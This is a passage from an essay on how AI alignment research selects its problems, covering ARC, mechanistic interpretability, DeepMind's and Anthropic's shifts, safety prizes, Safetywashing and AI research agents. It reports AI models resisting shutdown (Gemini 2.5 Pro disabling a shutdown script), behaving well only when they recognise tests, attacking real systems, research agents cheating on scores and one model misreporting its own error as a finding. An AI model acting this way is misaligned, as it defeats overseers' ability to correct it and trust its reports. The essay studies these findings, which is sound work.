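The order of events suggests that ARC's research shaped its hiring more than the reverse. Its job advertisements mention the puzzle test only after ARC turned to heuristic arguments, and ARC said it wanted theorists because of the new mathematical problems. ARC had two researchers at the start of 2022, so there were hardly any recruits who could have pushed it toward mathematics. Christiano, an IMO medallist who had already worked on the Löbian obstacle, could have done so himself. Later recruits may help to keep the agenda mathematical, since ARC asks its staff to help decide what to work on.

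### The distance from deep learning

The ELK report anticipated the objection that real AI systems don't reason with tidy Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues agreed that a trained network would be much messier. But they thought it would be strange for a method to work on messy systems and fail on a simple one, so they treated the simple case as a test that any solution has to pass. This is a good reason to reject methods that fail the test, but it gives less reason to expect that a method that passes will work on a real network. They accepted that experiments would eventually have to settle whether it does.

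A reader of the 2023 job advertisement wasn't convinced that the new open problems were worth solving. ARC's main paper on heuristic arguments discussed their uses in machine learning only in a brief final appendix, and many open mathematical questions are neither useful nor interesting. The reader saw little reason to drop other work for these problems except deference to a vision that ARC hadn't yet explained. The respondent called this reasonable and conceded that ARC's writing on the subject was unclear, but argued that the tools would help if they existed, so the main risk was that no one could build them.

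Deep learning has meanwhile advanced by training ever larger models, and ARC still can't explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Christiano (2026) gave his fullest answer to this in *Returning to ARC*, when he came back as executive director. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he wants a different approach ready if they do. He doesn't think theorists would learn much by waiting for better models, because his 2016 guess about what advanced AI would look like still describes the systems of 2026 well. ARC is also prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

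He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. The plan requires every behaviour of a network to have a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. It also requires that finding the explanation be not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of that at less than even. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. On these figures, the problem's distance from current practice is a reason for a few people to work on it, but not for most of the field. The figures are his guesses, and the 2021 hope of quick progress on ELK is a reason to be wary of the timetable.

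Another reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that formal work restricts the world until the question can be specified, which removes the parts people care about most. What a person meant by an instruction, for example, isn't a fact about the model's computation. Christiano didn't answer this reader directly, but he told another that ARC is starting with computations, where it can define exactly what it wants to explain, and will then move on to things people can observe. After that, it will have to say what makes something inside a model refer to the diamond itself and not to pictures of one. He called his ideas about this "far from a complete story".

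## Interpretability as reverse-engineering puzzles

ARC wants explanations of neural networks that a computer could check. Most interpretability researchers accept looser explanations that they test by experiment, and their field has attracted far more people. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the algorithm that a trained network has learned, as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program. Chris Olah, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, coined the name in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that he wanted to distinguish this work from the usual method at the time, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. The field may have grown partly because people who like puzzles enjoy taking networks apart.

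### A network that adds around a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, nine plus five makes two. The network's numbers wrapped around at 113, so 100 plus 50 made 37. The network was a transformer, the design used in today's language models, but with only one layer. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

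At first the network memorised the training examples and failed on everything else. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The network had learned a general method, and Neel Nanda, who did most of the analysis, worked out what it was.

The network begins by turning each number into a position on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then adds the two angles, α for the number a and β for the number b, using a formula from school trigonometry:

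$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

There is a similar formula for the sine. An angle starts again after a full turn, just as a clock does, so the network never has to subtract 113. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine is never more than 1, and here it reaches 1 only when c is the right answer.

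The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough in theory, but the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. For 100 plus 50, the right answer is 37. With frequency 14 alone, 37 scores 1 and 45 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and his colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they deleted everything except those five from its output, its error fell by 70 per cent.

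Reverse-engineering a network feels like solving a puzzle because the network stays the same while researchers study it, they can inspect every number in it even though the mechanism is hidden, and a deletion test soon shows whether they are wrong. It also comes close to having the assured solution that Kuhn required, since something in the network must be producing the right answers. But nothing guarantees that the mechanism is simple enough for a person to understand, and researchers still have to decide how much of a network's behaviour an explanation must cover.

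The solution also applied to fewer networks than one might expect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues found that networks can learn modular addition by a different algorithm, and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. They called the different algorithm "pizza" to distinguish it from Nanda's "clock". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on other kinds of arithmetic, describes the algorithm Nanda found as elegant but specific to modular addition.

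Still, solving the puzzle addressed a wider safety concern, that AI systems can suddenly gain new abilities. Grokking looked sudden, but once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. It had been growing steadily for thousands of training passes while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low, and the jump came when the network shed its memorised answers. However, the measure works only for small networks on this task, took a lot of manual work to find, and couldn't predict when a jump would come.

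### How newcomers got in

Nanda also used problems like this to bring people into the field. In December 2022 he published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list graded by difficulty so that beginners could find a first project. In 2023 Callum McDougall began setting monthly challenges. For each one, he gave entrants a small transformer trained on one simple task, such as recognising palindromes or sorting a list, and asked them to explain how it worked. Muehlhauser had proposed recruiting with a list of open problems in Friendly AI in 2012, but a beginner had a much better chance of finishing one of these interpretability problems.

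Interpretability also attracted people for reasons other than its puzzles. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many newcomers came from outside machine learning, often because they believed that understanding language models could reduce a threat to human existence. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, became a major route into the field. Charities linked to effective altruism gave millions in grants, and student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance", which is a reason to hire people for it whether or not they enjoy the work.

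Specialists in language processing had been looking inside neural networks since about 2016, using many of the methods that the newer interpretability movement later adopted. Their first dedicated workshop, in 2018, was popular immediately, but the newer movement accounts for much of the field's recent growth. It added money, training programmes and an argument about existential risk, and these probably explain more of the growth than the puzzles do, since similar puzzles had been available for years. The comparison isn't perfect, because the older work drew more on linguistics, which may appeal less to mathematicians.

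The older group complained that the newcomers kept reinventing its methods. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often started their history in 2021 or 2022, so many newcomers may never have heard of the earlier work. Learning through self-contained problems could have made this worse, since you can work out how a network detects palindromes without reading anything about the field's history.

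### Taste, and who passes it on

Nanda's 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability didn't define the term strictly. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote it as saying that the field "feels distinct" in its culture, its "research taste" and its ways of judging evidence. By this description, belonging to the field partly means sharing its taste.

Olah has treated research taste as something people can practise. His note *Research Taste Exercises* suggests writing down research ideas, asking a mentor to rate them and discussing the disagreements. Because students check their ideas against a mentor's judgment instead of the answer key they would have in a contest, they may also pick up the mentor's mistakes. In the modular addition paper, Nanda thanked Olah for his mentorship and wrote that the investigation would never have happened without it.

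Some critics think Olah's influence was too strong. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, evidently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (he refers to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as his own), wrote that the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture" around Olah. In his view, mechanistic interpretability had dominated for years and its disappointing results were foreseeable. If he is right, people worked on mechanistic interpretability because someone they admired did, and that could happen even in a field with no puzzle-solvers.

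Nanda himself provides the most direct support for the puzzle explanation. On 1 December 2025, he and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They thought basic science pursued out of curiosity probably got more effort than it deserved, "because it's what many researchers find most appealing". They also noticed their own strong bias toward fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques, and warned that it is easy to get "nerd-sniped", or absorbed in an interesting problem that doesn't matter.

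This is almost exactly the worry about puzzle-solvers, and it comes from people with no reason to belittle their own field. But it is an impression, and they admitted they found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. Tastes in the field also vary. In *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, one researcher reports having most enjoyed criticising existing interpretability work, because this was "highly conceptual" and clarified later thinking.

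Defenders of curiosity-driven research replied that nobody can plan the most important discoveries. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The Google DeepMind team accepted that some of the field should work this way, and said its own members disagreed about how much. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field on its results, noting for example that discovering one small mechanism in transformers led to better designs for another type of network. That shows interpretability can be useful, but better designs don't necessarily make networks safer.

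### Google DeepMind's change of course

The team's main evidence was its own work on sparse autoencoders. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is meant to have one clear meaning. Researchers scored these autoencoders on how accurately they reproduced the original activity with a given number of features.

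The team spent much of 2024 on the autoencoders and improved their scores. But it couldn't say what a better score meant, because the autoencoders never reproduced their input perfectly and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team learned more from trying to use them. It had predicted, for instance, that classifiers built on a few clear features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, simpler methods usually did better.

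So the team had a well-posed problem with a precise score, and had made progress on it without getting noticeably closer to what it wanted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress with "proxy tasks" instead, which are objective tests on current models that track progress toward a specific safety goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince you that the goal is now closer. Gowers had needed the same kind of judgment to decide that the party problem was worth months of work.

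One of the post's examples came from Anthropic. In the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The team had found the best direction by comparing the model's activity on two prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it. The subtraction itself might have pushed the model toward bad behaviour, though Nanda and his co-authors doubted it.

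Their other example needed no access to the model's internals. While working through a series of math problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. They stopped investigating once they had this explanation. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

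The team also wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially valued anything that might help if AI matched human abilities in two to five years. It advised researchers to follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and to move on if they couldn't find a task that confirmed their insight. It denied that Google had pressed it to prove itself useful, and noted that people outside AI companies, including Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a similar approach. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded that July, well before the announcement, Nanda said he no longer hoped for a complete account of a model.

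### The case for carrying on

Others in the field carried on. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher argues that a fix you don't understand may stop working without warning, while a full explanation would help you see when the fix is about to fail. Advanced AI may also differ greatly from current models, so knowledge that transfers to it is more valuable than a method that happens to work today.

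The researcher points to progress. In 2022, it took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a language model picks the right name to finish a simple sentence. By late 2025, researchers could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in models they had trained specially to be easy to understand, which is not how companies build their products. A commenter objected that full understanding is impossible because an AI takes in much of the world's detail, and no human mind can hold it all.

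Every known technique currently scores zero on the strongest measures of understanding. Researchers use weaker measures because nobody wants to write a paper whose results look no more impressive than earlier ones. The OpenAI researcher thinks the field should reward rigour more. This resembles the problem in economics, where journals' standards shaped which questions people studied, although the proposal here is to make the standard stricter.

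Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the first circuits, thinks the field lost confidence partly because it misread its own evidence. Neurons with several jobs were mainly explained by the idea that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated ideas into the same one. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* says that the example that introduced this explanation, which he and Olah found in 2019, was an error, and that he never saw another. He now thinks a neuron usually branches out into related ideas. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". These look unrelated unless you know the neuron's history. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found fewer than 2 per cent of neurons interpretable. From early checks of a recent language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron responses have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent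 remain unexplained.

These figures depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to is still a long way from knowing how the whole network makes a decision. But if he is right, many people spent years building tools to untangle something that wasn't very tangled, because they trusted a few early examples.

### Anthropic a year later

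Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued full understanding for longer than most. On 3 December 2026 it announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes the shift mostly to changes in the models. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning may catch fewer problems. Several had also misbehaved in ways the company needed to investigate, including by attacking real computer systems. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

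Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary language was going better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from that description. If the rebuilt version was close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Anthropic now uses such tools for some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough as a main line of defence.

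*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses these tools to criticise the whole pragmatic turn. You can't trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and the describing model may invent thoughts. The critic argues that once researchers judge interpretability by its performance on tasks, whatever beats simpler methods will survive, whether or not anyone understands the model better. On this view, the pragmatic turn strengthens the pull toward scorable problems.

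### The same people on different problems

Largely the same people worked on both agendas at Google DeepMind. Nanda led the modular addition paper and was first author of the 2025 announcement. Bilal Chughtai, Arthur Conmy and János Kramár, who are thanked in the modular addition paper, co-wrote the announcement, as did McDougall, who had set the monthly challenges. Three months before the announcement, Nanda, Conmy, Chughtai and Lindsey had co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey with contributors from across the field.

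This is good evidence that selection alone doesn't determine which problems people work on. These researchers had shown a taste for exact, self-contained problems, but they gave up the most ambitious version of that work when its results disappointed them and more urgent problems appeared. Neither company seems to have published the backgrounds of its interpretability recruits, so new staff could have contributed to the change. But at Google DeepMind, at least, the people who announced it had done the earlier work themselves.

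It is harder to say how much each cause mattered. Deadlines mattered to the teams at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Disappointing results also mattered a lot at Google DeepMind, which said it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about sparse autoencoders without testing them on practical tasks. At Anthropic, the company's needs are difficult to separate from those of safety, because a developer whose models attack real systems has to investigate, whatever its researchers would prefer to study.

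The history of economics suggested that people selected for exact work would respond to new incentives by taking up another kind of exact work. Google DeepMind's proxy tasks partly fit this pattern. But the team also wants to know whether a model's deception is malicious, and part of that problem is deciding what would count as an answer. Lindsey's group moved further from exact work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the group took a vague question, such as what a chatbot's "Assistant" persona is, and tried things until they understood it, using objective tasks mainly as a final check. Nanda and his co-authors considered the group unusually successful but advised most researchers to keep to stricter limits.

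The taste for puzzles seems to have survived. Nanda and his colleagues reassured readers who care about scientific beauty that pragmatic projects can satisfy them too, giving the example of "unpicking the puzzle of why Opus 4.5 is deceptive".

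## Prizes, benchmarks and tasks with a score

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose their new problems themselves. Outsiders can also influence what researchers work on by publishing a task with a scoring rule and offering money or recognition for high scores. They don't have to hire the entrants or even know who they are.

### How a score recruits

A scoring rule makes it easier for newcomers to start working on a problem. If the problem is ill-defined, they usually have to read years of argument and then find an experienced researcher willing to judge their ideas. With a scored problem, they can download the data and may learn the same evening whether an idea helps. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists competitions among the non-profit's activities and lowering barriers to entry among its aims.

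Scores and prizes also impress people who can't judge the research. In 2025 a benchmark called Cybench won a first prize from the same centre, and Stanford Law School celebrated the award in *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. An employer or a dean knows what a first prize is, but couldn't easily tell whether someone had produced a better definition of honesty.

Over time, a scored task favours whoever is best at reaching a fixed target. An entrant who suspects the target is wrong gains nothing by saying so and will probably leave. Scored tasks therefore select for puzzle-solvers even without an employer, though less strongly than hiring does, because entrants can drop the problem as soon as the contest ends.

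AI research as a whole had come to define progress by benchmarks before alignment organisations existed. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this change using interviews and computational analysis. Researchers and their funders had treated AI as a basic science from the 1950s to the late 1980s. Koch and Peterson credit the later focus on benchmarks, and the ever larger models it led to, with incredible achievements, but also blame it for ethical and environmental harms and for slow progress in explaining what models do. If they are right, alignment researchers who trained in machine learning may have learned there to want a score, even if they never entered an olympiad.

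### What prizes do to ideas

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied prizes as a way of developing and spreading ideas. They argued that one community, with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, had formed from overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good it can), the long-term future and threats to human existence. To show how the community sustains itself, they analysed four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, these activities reinforce one another, and members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

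A prize can have this effect without any scoring rule, since entrants must accept, at least while writing the entry, that the question matters. Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest rewarded arguments about the future of AI, with first prizes of $50,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Its judges relied on their own judgment, as did ARC's when they awarded the 2022 ELK prizes. Funders can therefore use prizes to buy conceptual work, though they need judges whom entrants trust.

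Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel communities, such as researchers on AI ethics, out of their detailed study. Without that comparison, they can't show how much prizes changed people's ideas and how much prizes attracted people who already agreed. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's introduction argued that a small group of industrialists limits what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* has since drawn on Ahmed and colleagues' account of the field's culture.

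### A prize for building benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety opened the SafeBench competition in March 2024 with money from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Entrants designed benchmarks for scoring other people's AI systems, rather than competing for a high score themselves.

They had eleven months. According to the announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, they could submit a paper published since the launch, or a thorough write-up with source code. The organisers required public code and data by default, and made exceptions case by case for benchmarks that dealt with dangerous abilities. A public list of prizes, *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, gives six criteria for judging the entries:

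- whether the benchmark clearly assesses the safety of AI systems
- whether progress on it would be beneficial
- whether it is fine-grained
- whether it is easy to evaluate
- whether its difficulty is appropriate
- whether it comes with code

Nearly a hundred entries arrived in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. Eight won, with three receiving $50,000 each and five receiving $20,000 each. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, which reported the results, stressed the first two criteria and ease of evaluation.

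No computer could have marked SafeBench entries on whether progress would be beneficial. The entrants' task was also partly ill-defined, because they had to decide which aspect of safety to measure and what would count as measuring it. Simon would have recognised this as giving a problem its structure. SafeBench therefore rewarded people for formulating problems, which contests like the IMO never do, but only if the formulation ended in a score. Someone with a good argument that nobody yet knows what honesty in an AI means could not enter it. The winning benchmarks then became fixed targets for later researchers.

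The prize may not have caused much of this work. One first-prize winner, AgentDojo, tests whether AI agents stay useful and secure under attack. Its developers, Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich, had already presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had reasons to build it other than the $50,000 prize.

### When a safety score measures ability

Four months after SafeBench opened, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of them at the same centre, published *Safetywashing*, a study of the safety benchmarks already in use. They asked whether a better score meant that a model was safer or only that it was more capable. They defined safetywashing as presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

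They took 26 chat models and collected their results on twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting all the tests on the same scale, they combined them into one number for each model:

$$\text{ability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model i's result on test j. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, sets the weights $w_j$ to spread the models' scores as far apart as possible. The resulting ability score captured 71 per cent of the variation in the twelve tests. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the ability ranking with each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

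For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with general ability is hardly more distinct from it than another ability test would be. The study treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with ability |
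|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
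| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked how capable a model was, so a company could train a larger model, change nothing else and report an improvement in truthfulness. The negative correlations are more worrying for safety, because the more capable models flattered users more and had more dangerous knowledge.

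One benchmark result shows how a choice of formula can cause the confusion. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. If c is the confidence and p(c) the share of answers that are right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

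$$\text{Brier} = E\left[(p(c)-c)^2\right] + E\left[p(c)(1-p(c))\right]$$

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A hypothetical model that is always 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another that is always 99 per cent sure but right only 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Across the chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, whereas a measure based on the first part alone correlated at 0.20.

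Researchers who study oversight could object that they don't use benchmarks the way Ren and colleagues assume. They often compare two methods of supervising the same model, so neither method can benefit from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accepted that this works as long as everyone does it, but expected people to stop once a benchmark became popular. In image recognition, researchers had proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later papers gradually stopped using them. Google DeepMind had reported performance on one set of questions as a safety result, even though the set's creators had included it only for comparison.

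They gave three reasons for safetywashing. People assume that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. All three could apply in a field with no contest winners.

The individual correlations are out of date, since the strongest models in the study included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, both from 2024. The study's own results suggest that such figures change over time. ANLI, a set of language questions written to fool the best models of its time, may once have measured something separate from ability, but by 2024 it correlated with ability at 0.82. In newer models, ability can also raise a safety score in a way that the 2024 correlations do not account for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it could recognise them.

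Ren and colleagues proposed better measurement as the remedy. They wanted every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with general capabilities, and they defined AI safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress. They left out transparency and several other areas because these had no well-established benchmarks. Applied strictly, their definition would exclude an ill-defined problem until someone found a way to score it. They accepted that speculation can identify new kinds of failure, and gave an AI's willingness to accept correction as an example, but they called alignment theory as a whole a counterproductive guide for machine learning research.

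### What scores are good for

*Safetywashing* also shows why a field needs scores, which can settle questions that more argument would not. For most of the areas it covers, the study sets out verbal arguments for and against working on them, and many sound equally convincing. On attacks that trick a model, for instance, one side argues that a truly intelligent system won't fall for simple tricks, so larger models will solve the problem. The other side argues that attackers will get better too. The measurements didn't fully support either side. More capable models did much better on older tests such as ANLI, but were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

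Scores also let later researchers build on earlier work without sharing its assumptions. Weak-to-strong supervision dates from 2023, and three years later Wen and colleagues could compare their agents' methods with four older ones on the same held-out data. Researchers can build on mathematical proofs in the same way, as they did in work on the Löbian obstacle. Research on what honesty means accumulates much more slowly, because someone who rejects an earlier definition can rarely use the results that depend on it.

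A benchmark can only expose false claims about what it measures. TruthfulQA could show that a model repeats a popular myth, but researchers needed a different kind of work, comparing models with each other, to discover that the benchmark had mostly been measuring ability.

### AI agents as researchers

In the weak-to-strong experiment, nine copies of Claude scored far higher than human researchers had. Anthropic still influenced where the agents searched by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas. They still scored almost three times the human baseline, but made much less progress than the agents that had them.

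In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader experiment on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a small model and tested it, then repeated the cycle. The measure was the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

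A model that rises from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had its own set of public benchmarks, usually three to five. Anthropic rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and it forbade Claude to train the model on its own well-behaved answers. Each comparison started from one model, so the agents couldn't raise the score by switching to a larger one. This avoids much of the problem that *Safetywashing* describes.

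Claude closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. Its best methods also worked on benchmarks it hadn't seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20 per cent. The best entries were much closer, with Claude's beating the best human one by 20 per cent. The researchers also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing a result, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

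Anthropic then ran a test closer to its real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the version Anthropic released had closed 72 per cent. Its winning method needed only about 2,000 training examples. This result is much more encouraging than the earlier weak-to-strong trial on Claude Sonnet 4.

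The agents mostly refined what other people had published. Of their proposals for reducing flattery, 98 per cent used a single known technique, which trains a model on its own answers that didn't flatter. Claude contributed a better way to produce those answers, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote. This work is useful, and much human research is similar. But Anthropic acknowledged that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and agents that work from scores won't find those.

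More attempts also make the best score less trustworthy, even when nobody cheats. Suppose each method's score is the sum of a real improvement and a gain from quirks of the test, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 attempts will score about 3.5 on average, of which 1.8 is real. The best of 10,000 will score about 5.4, of which 2.7 is real. The extra attempts found a better method, but the score now overstates its quality by 2.7 instead of 1.8. Testing the winner on new data corrects this if the new test has different quirks, which is why the unseen benchmarks were important in Anthropic's experiment.

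A monitoring model found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents could submit as many answers as they liked. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

### When the agents have no score

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work and graded them against the standard it would expect of an employee. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

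*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the same project, found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. The models could suggest promising research directions, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities.

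Anthropic's agents probably did better because they had a score. When it fell, they could see that their last idea was bad, whereas an agent doing open-ended work has to notice this for itself. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that fits this explanation. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' own authors reviewed both results and rejected them. The agents had criticised their own drafts, often correctly, but they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models.

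This evidence is thin, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive. But the results from Epoch AI's larger set of tasks suggest the same conclusion. Epoch AI has separately warned of a streetlight effect in forecasts that extrapolate from what is easiest to measure. It would be the same mistake to take the 85 per cent on deception as a sign that agents could soon run all alignment research.

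### Where the saved time goes

The weak-to-strong agents cost about $22 an hour each. At that price, a manager who wants visible results will get far more of them from a scored problem than from an unscored one, and may well move the budget toward scored problems. But the same price makes it wasteful to keep a good researcher on scored work. Wen and colleagues hope that the second effect will be stronger and that people will turn to vaguer problems. Epoch partly automated the small job of making basic charts once a model could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try.

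People who hand scored problems over to AI agents don't necessarily move to unscored ones. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, and they want people to find measures that agents can improve "without overfitting". This work needs judgment about what matters, as SafeBench did, but it also turns more of the field into scored problems. So far, cheap AI labour seems to have strengthened the pull toward scored problems, because the clearest new demand it has created is for more ways to score work.

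Anthropic suggests that if agents discover a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects, it could be used to train them to judge "fuzzier" work, such as planning a research project. Solving a well-posed problem would then help with ill-defined ones. The failed attempt on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that such a method isn't yet available.

Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE to score models' research taste. It has 92 pairs of proposals for empirical safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Those researchers would get about 77 per cent right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60 per cent, and the worst did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

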